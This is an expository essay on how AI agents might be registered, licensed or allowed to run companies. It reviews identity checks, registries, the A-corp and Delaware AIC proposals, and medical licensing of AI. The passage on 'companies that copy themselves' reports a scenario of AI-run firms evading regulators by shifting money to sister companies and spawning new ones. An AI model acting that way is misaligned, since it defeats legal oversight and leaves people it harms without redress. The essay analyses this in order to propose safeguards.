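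Overall, providers didn't ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies and didn't ask for any in 22 percent. The results below come from the international part of the experiment, which included only a few American providers.

| Version of the email | Inquiries that got a reply | Replies asking for no identification | Replies asking for certified identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 55% | 16% | 34% |
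| Penalties mentioned | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| Extra payment offered | 50% | 12% | 28% |
| Corruption risk | 46% | 19% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 42% | 13% | 37% |

Providers were less likely to answer the suspicious customers, but those who did were hardly any stricter with them. Mentioning penalties didn't help either. Offering extra money made providers less likely to ask for certified documents, but also less likely to waive documents altogether, so it isn't clear that a criminal would gain from it.

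American providers did worse. About 42 percent of those who replied asked for no documents, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American part of the experiment asked for notarised ones. Most of the 1,722 firms never replied, but the great majority of these also ignored a harmless inquiry the researchers sent later. The study counted offers rather than finished companies, so some of the firms that asked for no documents might have asked for a passport later.

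Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also reports this result. In several countries that regulate them, providers had nearly perfect records, which suggests identity checks can work if somebody supervises the people making them.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter laws. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that a customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to approach about 11 providers in the first round and about 10 in the second. They consider the difference too small to mean much, and the two rounds covered different firms, but there is no clear improvement.

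### Checking who is on the register

During that decade several governments also tried making companies declare their real owners on a public register. The British register didn't require proof. Findley and colleagues mention entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX.

The UK has since required new directors to verify their identity before they form a company or join an existing company's board. The rule took effect on 18 November 2025, and existing directors and controlling owners had a year to do the same (Companies House, the British registrar, 2025).

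By the end of June 2026, only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of controlling owners had told the registrar that their identity was verified (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). Many evidently waited for the deadline. By 11 November, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements attached to their annual filing, and another 11.4 percent were on their way to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The first prosecutions ended in September with fines for three directors (Young, 2026, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*).

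These checks should get rid of fake directors such as Mr XXXXXX. They won't stop a swindler from paying a real person to be a director, but investigators will at least have somebody to question.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. The database was closed to the public, so the shop owner could never have used it to look up Alder Timber's owners, but the police could have.

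### What registration costs, and who wants it

Tracing owners is only worthwhile if businesses register. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues counted the official steps needed to open a small business legally in 85 countries. Canada required two steps, which took two days and cost about $280. Mozambique charged slightly less, but its 19 steps took at least 149 business days. Italy required 16 steps, which took 62 business days and cost nearly $4,000.

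Countries that required more steps to register a company had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but their products were no better. The steps may not have caused the corruption, since corrupt officials may invent steps to collect bribes. Many of the steps also had nothing to do with recording a name and address. Still, a legislature that wants AI agents to register should keep the form short.

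Even a cheap and simple registration procedure may attract few volunteers. *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms in Sri Lanka* (De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2013) reports an experiment with small unregistered businesses. Explaining to some owners how to register and offering to refund the fees made no difference. When other owners were offered a payment worth between half a month's and a month's profit for a typical firm, about a fifth registered, and about half did so for two months' profit.

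The most common obstacle was land, since many owners couldn't produce the right papers for their premises. For most of the others, registration probably wasn't worth the trouble. When the researchers returned between 15 and 31 months later, average profits were higher among the firms that had registered, but mostly because a few had grown quickly.

The Sri Lankan firms were mostly honest businesses with customers nearby. A principal who wants to avoid lawsuits has a stronger reason than they did to stay off a register, because registering would help people sue him.

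### A responsible person for each AI agent

Hadfield would require every AI agent to have an identified person or business legally responsible for what it does, and would require disclosure of that name in every transaction. She models this on the rule for out-of-state companies, so an agent "doing business" in a state would need somebody people could sue in the local courts.

Most of a company's register entry could be adapted to agents. A unique number could replace the unique name, and the responsible person's address could replace the company's. An annual filing requirement would remove agents that nobody uses any more. The out-of-state rule would need more changes. An agent that sells online and ships goods across state lines would often fall outside it, so a statute for agents would have to apply wherever the customers are.

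The registration form should also have separate entries for who accepts legal papers and who is liable for harm. A company's registered agent only receives papers, while Hadfield's responsible person would also be liable. If a statute required only "a person who can be sued", a trader selling non-existent tables might pay an office in Wilmington $100 a year to fill that role, and customers would have an address but nobody who owed them money.

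The responsible person could be a shell company. An AI agent registered to an anonymous American company would be traceable only to that company. The simplest remedy would be to verify the identity of a human behind each entry, as the UK now does for directors, though this would give principals another reason not to register.

Hadfield and Koh also mention making the registered person accountable for "any and all" of an agent's actions, and warn that this raises legal and incentive problems. For example, the shop owner might stop using a bookkeeping agent if she were liable for everything it did, including mistakes that only its developer could have prevented. The statute could divide liability between her and the developer and still give customers only one name to contact.

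Blycha and colleagues would tie agents more closely to people. In their scheme, an agent is a legal object, like a van, and its entry in an independent registry connects it to one or more legal persons. The entry comes with an agreement that software can read. If the shop owner's agreement allowed payments of up to $500, software would check every payment against it and could refuse one for $700. She could end the agent's authority by revoking the agreement.

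One proposal would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, with organisations dealing only with registered agents. The registry would also settle who is entitled to what an agent produces, since an agent can be valuable property. This might attract honest owners, as land registers attract people who want to borrow against their houses.

Their scheme depends on owners knowing which agents they have, but Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now contain AI agents that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge. They list testing the scheme in practice as an open question, so there is no evidence yet of how many agents it would miss. Others would go beyond treating agents as objects. For instance, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), a software executive and Delaware's secretary of state, want a new kind of legal entity for agents.

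### Werbach's three tiers

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes voluntary registration meant to attract principals. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record defined attributes and offer legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive. Courts could still ignore the liability limit in cases of abuse, as they do with companies.

Full registration would require a surety bond, a guarantee that a fixed sum will be available for claims. A program on a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers) would hold the bond, and a contract readable by both people and software would set out how to resolve disputes. If the trader behind a table-selling agent had posted a $20,000 bond, an injured buyer could be paid even after the trader had spent everything else. Somebody would still have to decide whether the table was defective,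 because the program that releases the money can't inspect it.

Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk of AI agents. Insurance would then make registration more attractive, and the cycle could sustain itself without a government mandate.

The Sri Lankan result suggests that the benefits of registration would have to be large, and limited liability may not be enough for the principals who matter most. In the earlier example, a trader's table injures a buyer and causes $10,000 of damage. Suppose that registering his AI agent would make the trader as easy to find as a registered shop.

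| The trader's position | Most he could have to pay | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $10,000 | $1,600 |
| Registered, no limit | $10,000 | $7,200 |
| Registered, limit of $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,600 |
| Registered, limit of $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,440 |

With a limit of $5,000, he would be worse off registering than hiding. Registering would leave him better off only if the limit were below about $2,200, and the injured buyer would then recover less than a quarter of her loss.

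A trader who is already easy to find would gladly accept the $5,000 limit, since it would halve his expected liability. But he can get similar protection by forming an ordinary company. Werbach's legal protections would therefore mostly attract principals whom customers can already find, unless the protections offered something a company doesn't.

Access to banks and platforms might be a better incentive to register. A Sri Lankan carpenter could sell chairs to his neighbours without registering, whereas an AI agent needs a payment account and usually a platform to sell on. If banks and platforms insisted on registration, a trader who stayed unregistered would lose his customers. Insurance could have a similar effect if customers came to expect it. Werbach argues that this would happen without a mandate, but that is still a forecast.

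Some AI agents are already on a blockchain register. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a system with separate registries for identities, client feedback and independent checks of agents' work. An agent's identifier combines the address of the registry with a number that goes up by one at each registration. It contains no legal name or address, so it doesn't help a customer serve legal papers on anyone. The entry is also a transferable token, so a swindler might be able to buy one that already has good feedback.

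A private register could require its members to give their names and addresses. Hadfield doubts that this would be enough, because private arrangements bind only the people who join them. If a table collapsed on a customer's dinner guest, the guest would not have joined any such arrangement and would need a public register to find the seller.

### Registers that list providers or systems

Governments have so far paid more attention to the companies behind AI systems than to individual agents. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act would create a registry at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls it a "registry for trusted AI agents", but the bill would register the agents' providers.

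The proposal is mainly about access. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large online platforms would have to admit shoppers' agents from other companies on the same terms as the shoppers themselves. Amazon, for example, could no longer exclude an assistant just because it came from a competitor. In return, the agents would have to protect users' data, follow users' instructions and not put their own interests first. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules.

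The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Providers could register by declaring that they met the requirements, and the FTC or an approved certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. Someone who ran an agent only for themselves would also count as a provider, so the furniture shop owner would have to register if she built her own shopping agent and wanted to use a platform's official access.

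Platforms could refuse agents whose providers aren't registered, which gives providers a reason to register. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, as Perplexity's Comet does on Amazon. Such an agent might reach the same shops without using the official access.

A register of providers is much easier to maintain than a register of agents, because one provider's entry can cover millions of agents. Registering providers works well when the fault lies with the provider, for instance if all its agents leak customers' addresses. It is less useful when one user misuses a sound product. The draft would require agents to keep records of their actions, but while the user could request these records, a person the user cheated could not.

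The bill doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract or who bears the loss when the agent exceeds its instructions. The official access and the technical standards would also have to be built. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, which discussed the draft, noted that such prerequisites were not yet in place. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

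The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Providers of systems for most high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, must enter their name, contact details and the system's purpose before putting it on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The database would list a hiring agent once, however many employers used it, and wouldn't list an agent that sells tables.

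Since 2022, China has required any provider whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file its name, the type of algorithm and an assessment of its own service within ten working days of starting to offer it. The provider must then display the filing number on its website or app. The authorities have since applied the same requirement to public chatbots. The number identifies the company that provides the algorithm, but a customer cheated by someone else's agent would still have to ask that company who was using the agent.

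## Companies run by AI agents

Some lawyers and legislators would go beyond registering AI agents or their providers and put an agent in charge of its own company, which a cheated customer could sue.

Software already manages a few businesses. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the goods, sets the prices and hires the staff. But Luna can't own the goods, and if the shop doesn't pay a supplier, the supplier's claim is against the people or company behind Luna.

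### What a company has that software lacks

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The furniture shop owner's company owns the tables and holds the lease. If she falls behind on her own credit card, the card issuer can't simply take the tables, and if she sells the company to her sister, the lease continues. If the company collapses owing $90,000, she loses what she invested but normally keeps her house.

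That last protection, limited liability, has exceptions. She must still pay for harm she causes by her own carelessness. Courts can also "pierce the veil" and make her pay the company's debts after fraud, or if she mixed its money with her own or gave it far too little money for the risks it ran.

Arbel and colleagues expect people to want a similar separation for their agents. Someone who only partly trusts an agent won't give it access to all their bank accounts, but might give it a company with $50,000 in it. Suppliers would benefit too, because the company would still owe them money after the copy of the agent that placed the order had disappeared.

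Blycha and colleagues consider legal personhood for AI possible but problematic. They think the most important feature of a legal person is that the law can enforce consequences when it breaks an obligation, and nobody can jail an AI system. They cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay the passenger, who could have recovered nothing from a chatbot with no money.

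The main proposals avoid part of this objection by giving the software no rights. The company is the legal person, and the agent only runs it. A court can't jail a company either, but it can take the company's money.

### Whether existing law already allows it

In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how software could control a company without any new law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. A founder forms an LLC, writes an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the software's decisions, transfers some money to it and resigns. This leaves the company with no members and the software in sole control. The model LLC statute dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule.

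Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepted the argument in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) and found it alarming. He thought software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a state that banned control by software would lose business to states that didn't. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human for the police to arrest is an advantage.

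Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who also wrote on the question in 2018, thought Bayern had misread the law. Courts interpret a statute as a whole, and LLC statutes are written throughout on the assumption that a company has members. Scherer thought a judge was unlikely to conclude that legislators had allowed ownerless companies by leaving one rule off a list of rules that members can't change. His reading seems more natural, though only a test case could settle the matter.

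In a July 2026 article, Nay and Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, recall Nay's earlier argument that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI commission that an agent probably couldn't start an LLC in the state, because the rules contain various "human touches". These statements can both be true, since running a company is different from forming one.

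In practice, few people need Bayern's method. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but an LLC doesn't need a board. One person can form an LLC, remain its only member and approve the agent's decisions without reading them. This gives the agent the use of a company's assets, contracts and limited liability, so a new legal form has to offer more than these.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI agents. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, which many states don't require for an LLC, and a sale would take effect only when the public record showed the new owner. There would also be a secure way to tell who may act for the company. Each A-corp would have a number, as a passport does, because names are easy to confuse.

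Control of an A-corp would depend on digital keys. The owner gives a managing agent the master key, and whoever holds that key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents and cancel them later. In a furniture business, one agent might have a token for reading suppliers' prices and another for buying up to $100 of packaging. The bank's computer checks each payment against a public registry. This check doesn't depend on how many agents there are, or on whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's.

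The law would treat anything an agent does with a valid token as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp couldn't, because its agents would have no separate legal existence. If the packaging agent cheated a supplier, the A-corp would owe the money, and the record of tokens would lead back to the master key and the owner.

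Arbel and colleagues also want the A-corp to provide thick identity, the sorting of agents by their goals. They argue that agents would sort themselves, so courts wouldn't have to. Any agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and under their plan A-corps would hold both. If a manager shared its master key with an agent pursuing different goals, that agent could empty the account, and the manager would have no legal remedy. The manager would therefore share full control only with agents it trusted to share its goals.

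In one example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy controls the A-corp, it won't give the Copenhagen copy the master key, but it might let that copy find a taxi to the airport. Some managers will misjudge their partners, and their A-corps will run out of money to pay for computing. The A-corps that survive should mostly be those whose agents work towards the same goals. Fining such an A-corp would then hinder the goal that led to the harm.

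The first part is plausible, because ordinary business partners choose one another in much the same way. The part about survival is weaker, because competition removes A-corps that waste money but not those that make money by hurting other people. A group of agents that all agreed to take deposits for tables that don't exist might last longer than an honest group that argued about prices.

The agents also don't own the money. A human owner can withdraw the profits or close the A-corp, so an agent with goals of its own has less reason to protect the account. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might pay their agents by letting them spend some of the money as they like, but few shop owners would welcome that.

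A bigger difficulty is that an A-corp, like any trader with little money, can't lose more than it has. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 sells electric armchairs to hotels. For $1,500 a year it could subscribe to a service that warns it about faulty models. Without it, there is a 1 percent chance each year that a chair starts a fire and causes $400,000 of damage. The expected damage is $4,000 a year, so the subscription is worth buying. But the A-corp can lose only $50,000, so its own expected loss is $500 a year. An agent that looks after the A-corp's money will therefore not subscribe.

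Limited liability for the owners doesn't solve this problem. Arbel and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that owners often can't prevent what their agents do, so making them pay wouldn't deter anything. But the owner chooses the agent, decides how much money to put in and collects the profits, unlike a hotel guest, who can do nothing about the chair. Their other argument, that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, has the same weakness as Werbach's incentive to register, since an ordinary LLC already offers limited liability. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

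The proposal for A-corps would eventually make them compulsory for agents that act in public, on the assumption that too few people would adopt them voluntarily. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, and those that didn't might share liability for the harm it caused.

### Delaware's draft and Argentina's proposal

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering a cautious version of the idea. In 2025 its legislature asked the state's AI commission to write a law by January 2026 for testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would be managed by an AI agent. AICs would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that relaxes some rules for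 a supervised test.

Each AIC would have exactly one member. The company-law chapter would allow that member to be a human, but only companies and other organisations could apply to the sandbox, so in practice another company would own every AIC. The member would name a human representative, whom Delaware's courts could summon. Nothing in the draft makes that person liable for the AIC's debts.

A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the secretary of state and including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide each application, usually within 30 days. The applicant would have to explain the risks, provide a plan for winding up the business and swear that it could switch the agent off. The applicant could ask for exemptions from state rules, including licensing requirements, but the agency responsible for a rule could refuse. A test could last up to 24 months, and the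 secretary of state could end it at once on reasonable suspicion of a violation.

The draft also closes the gap Bayern described. An AIC with no member would dissolve regardless of its operating agreement, and one AIC couldn't own another.

| | A-corp | Delaware's AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Human required | Disclosed human owners | A human representative of the member company |
| Capital | No fixed amount, but too little can cost the owners their protection | A minimum set by the secretary of state, held in cash or similar assets |
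| Insurance | Left to the market | Optional |
| Supervisor | A public registry and the courts | The sandbox committee and the secretary of state |
| Owner's liability | Limited, with the usual exceptions | Limited if the AIC had enough capital, but not for fraud, wilful violations of law or business the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose |
| Status in late 2026 | An academic proposal | A draft that nobody has introduced in the legislature |

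Courts struggle with whether software can know or intend anything. Under one provision, they would presume that the agent and the AIC knew any fact the agent held or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. An agent trained on much of the public internet would be presumed to know a great deal, so an AIC that sold a chair with a well-known, dangerous defect would have trouble claiming it didn't know.

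Other provisions are less helpful to outsiders. The AIC could do business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines to exclude individuals. Read literally, the definition would let an AI-run shop in the sandbox sell to hotels but not to ordinary shoppers, although the draft also mentions consumer complaints. Anyone who did business with the AIC after receiving the required warnings would have to bring disputes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries. The public would have no right to see most of the records applicants gave the state.

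Spotlight Delaware reports that the main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, wants to protect owners from liability for what the AI might do. According to Jenkins (2026), the legal scholar Ann Lipton doubts the new form would provide that protection. Jenkins also questions why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI, giving the example of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. The draft partly supports Lipton's doubt, because a member would remain liable for its own conduct. The agent would also have to record every action it took, and The Innovation Attorney, a legal blog, suggests that this log could be used as evidence to defeat the owner's protection. For example, it might show that the owner saw the AIC moving into a business outside its stated purpose and did nothing.

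Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year from registering companies, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points to another conflict of interest, because the official who would run the programme and the founder of a firm helping to build it jointly made the public case for the plan.

James Comer, who chairs the US House oversight committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The bill will probably reach the legislature in 2027. Because it includes a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC, it would need three fifths of the votes in each house.

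In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category of company that AI agents would operate with no humans inside it. *A Company That Was Nobody*, an essay in favour of the idea, recounts the argument that followed. Harari, who at Davos had compared AI systems to migrants, warned that such companies would give machines a key to our financial, economic and political systems. Milei replied by quoting a passage from one of Harari's own books about how people have always used fictions to organise collective work.

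Milei is right that every company is a legal fiction, but conventional companies have people in them who can refuse an order, leak a document or go to prison. A law that allowed companies without such people would need other safeguards, such as compulsory capital or insurance. Otherwise, creditors could rely only on a company's bank balance.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law bars the state from granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and since 2024 Utah has prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. All three laws are in force. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) counts at least four such states.

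The laws would stop Luna from owning a shop in Idaho under its own name. They probably wouldn't stop an LLC from owning the shop and letting Luna run it, because the LLC is the legal person. Delaware's AIC might cause a small dispute, because the draft counts an AI agent as a "person" when it refers to the manager. A court in Utah might refuse to recognise that usage, but it could still treat the AIC as a company and order it to pay its debts.

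A state that wanted to keep software out of company management would have to prohibit it explicitly. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Such a ban would be difficult to enforce against an owner who keeps the title of manager but always follows an AI agent's advice.

### Companies that copy themselves

Markovic reports on a December 2026 paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI. They call a company run by software a machine corporation, or M-corp. In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already accepts companies governed by software, and do business in the US and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the M-corps file court challenges, move whatever money they can to sister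 companies and form new ones to hold it.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI-run corporations pose no special problem of control because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. That is true of any single company, but dissolution helps less if the business has moved to another company before the court signs the order, or if a foreign government created the company and won't dissolve it.

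Arbel and colleagues expect agents to form few A-corps, because each one would cost money to register and capitalise and would complicate the business. They note that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But a smaller business may split itself up, as in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite elsewhere in the paper. A New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. When one cab badly injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that thin capital alone was not enough to make the owner pay personally. An agent could set up such companies much more cheaply than the owner did with paper forms and lawyers' fees.

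Compulsory registration would make copying harder. If banks checked the registry before every payment, a court could freeze an A-corp's money within seconds, and the public list of owners would reveal sister companies. A foreign M-corp would not appear on that list, but banks could refuse to deal with companies whose owners they couldn't identify. Hoel and Aguirre likewise suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

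Their main demand is that every company have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They argue that an M-corp can compare the expected fine with the expected profit, whereas human managers must also worry about prison. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Britain has the same problem with people who are paid to be company directors in name only.

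### Who pays for a $400,000 fire

Suppose the AI-run armchair shop has $50,000 and no debts. It sells a hotel twenty chairs from a faulty batch, and one of them starts a fire that causes $400,000 of damage. A court finds the shop liable for all of it. The hotel could seek the money from several people, depending on how the law has organised the shop.

| How the shop is organised | Who pays the first $50,000 | Who pays the other $350,000 |
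|---|---|---|
| No company, with the agent as the owner's tool | The owner | The owner, if she has it |
| An ordinary LLC | The LLC | Nobody, unless a court pierces the veil or the owner was careless herself |
| A company with no owner, as Bayern described | The company | Nobody |
| An A-corp | The A-corp | Nobody, with the same exceptions as for an LLC, though the hotel knows whom to pursue |
| Delaware's AIC | The AIC | Perhaps the member company, if it has the money |
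| A company with a responsible human, as Hoel and Aguirre want | The company | That human, if the law makes them liable for its debts and they can pay |

In some of these cases the hotel might also sue the chair's manufacturer or the agent's developer. An Argentine company would be in the same position as Bayern's if the law did not require an owner's guarantee, extra capital or insurance.

The Delaware result depends on two provisions that are hard to reconcile. Under the draft, a member isn't liable for the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", just because it is the member. But the draft also requires the member to add money whenever the AIC falls below the required capital, and allows creditors to enforce this duty. If the secretary of state had set the minimum at $25,000, the shop would need more than $425,000 after the fire to cover both the minimum and the $400,000 debt.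 The member would have to add just over $375,000, and the hotel would recover everything.

A court could enforce this duty in full, but that would leave little of the limited liability that the drafters wanted. If it ignored the duty, the hotel would be left with $50,000. The hotel could also argue that $50,000 was never "sufficient capital" for a business selling electric chairs to hotels. If the court agreed, the member would lose part of its protection. Even if the hotel won, the member might be a company with little money of its own. The member would have had to prove its finances when it applied, but the draft doesn't require it to keep $375,000 in reserve.

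The remaining $350,000 is therefore uncertain under every design in the table, and whether the hotel recovers it depends mostly on the defendant's wealth. Compulsory insurance of, say, $500,000 would solve that problem under any of the designs. It would also restore the incentive to take care, which limited liability removed. An insurer expecting to pay $4,000 a year for such fires could offer a lower premium to shops that subscribe to the $1,500 warning service, and an agent trying to save money would then subscribe.

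## Medical licensing: examination, supervised practice and limits on scope

Medicine relies heavily on checks made before anyone treats a patient, because insurance can pay a hotel for a fire but does little for a patient who has died from the wrong drug. The doctor who saw the furniture shop owner about her back needed about a decade of education and training to get a licence. Several proposals would put AI through similar stages, and Utah has already let an AI system do one small part of a doctor's job.

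### What each part of a doctor's licence shows

A future American doctor normally spends four years at medical school and passes the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a three-step test of mostly multiple-choice questions. She also works under senior doctors as a resident, usually for three to seven years, although many states license her after one or two. Once licensed, she must keep taking courses, and the state medical board can suspend or revoke her licence if she harms patients.

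A doctor's degree shows that teachers watched her for years, some of that time with patients. The examination shows that she knows the medicine, regardless of her teachers' opinion of her. Residency shows how she treats a confused patient at four in the morning with half the records missing, which is harder to test on paper. Continuing education is weaker evidence, since it often shows little more than attendance. A new doctor has no disciplinary record to judge her by, but the threat of discipline gives her a reason to be careful, and a clean record after twenty years is some evidence that she can be trusted.

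A medical licence normally covers all of medicine and surgery, so a dermatologist who removed an appendix would not be practising without a licence. However, hospitals decide which procedures each doctor may perform, so she would have trouble finding somewhere to operate. The tasks that a practitioner may lawfully perform are called the scope of practice. State law sets a narrower scope for nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training that allows them to diagnose and prescribe.

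Even scores on multiple-choice questions predict patient outcomes to some extent. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied 60,958 admissions to Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attacks or heart failure, all treated by doctors who had trained abroad. Each extra point on the second step of the USMLE was associated with a 0.2 percent fall in the death rate. But all these doctors had also been through medical school and residency, so the study can't show how well the examination predicts the performance of a person or AI agent that has done neither.

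### What an examination shows about an AI

Language models have been passing medical examinations since 2023, but a pass is weaker evidence of practical skill in software than in a person. A person who knows which painkillers are dangerous for patients with kidney disease has almost certainly learned to ask patients about their kidneys, but software can have that knowledge and still fail to ask.

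An Oxford-led experiment shows how wide the gap can be between a chatbot's clinical knowledge and how well it helps people. Bean and colleagues reported it in a 2025 preprint, *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, which could use whatever it normally would, such as a search engine.

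| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care and better at naming conditions. Chatbot users often left out important details. In other conversations, the chatbot mentioned the right condition but the user ignored it.

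The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from spring 2024 and are much weaker than those people use now. Newer models may be far better at drawing out the missing details. The lesson about examinations depends less on the models' age, because an examiner who had tested these systems only on written cases would have passed them and missed the problem.

GPT-4o did better when professionals used it. Korom and colleagues (2025) examined 39,849 visits in a study that OpenAI ran with the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health. Clinicians who had a GPT-4o tool check their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. A clinician knows which facts to give the model and can reject a bad suggestion. Results like these would therefore justify licensing the tool for use by clinicians, but not for direct use by the public.

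The American College of Physicians wants AI kept to a supportive role, but some doctors and investors would go much further. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint article in the medical journal *JAMA*, disagrees with the College, and the investment firm Khosla Ventures carries it on its website. Answering the question in the title requires trials in which patients deal with the AI alone, which no written examination can replace.

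### Device or practitioner

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently treats most clinical AI as a medical device. The manufacturer states an intended use, such as flagging suspicious spots on lung scans, and the FDA judges whether the product is safe and effective for that use, not whether it has good judgement in general. According to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks.

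A general model fits this system badly. It can discuss a rash, a lung scan and a prescription in one conversation, so its intended use would be hard to specify. It is also unclear whom the FDA should hold responsible when one company built the model, another adapted it and a third supplied an add-on. Bressman and colleagues therefore propose, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, to license such models much as states license clinicians. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the parallels. The last column of the table below adds the main weakness of each.

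| Part of the licence | Proposed version for AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and examination | Tests of each skill the AI will use | A high score says little about skills nobody tested |
| Residency | A supervised pilot at an accredited health system | Results from a large hospital may not hold in a rural clinic |
| Scope of practice | A list of permitted functions, patients and degrees of autonomy | Real patients rarely have only the problem on the list |
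| Continuing education | Updated tests every year, with reports on clinical results | The model may change many times in a year |
| Discipline | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or revocation | The software has no career to lose, though its developer has a business |

The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for the mistakes of an AI with a restricted licence, and liability would shift to the developer as the AI gained independence. This is sensible, because a doctor who no longer reviews the AI's decisions can't prevent its errors. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the proposal a clever thought experiment and says it would be difficult in practice to define who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise.

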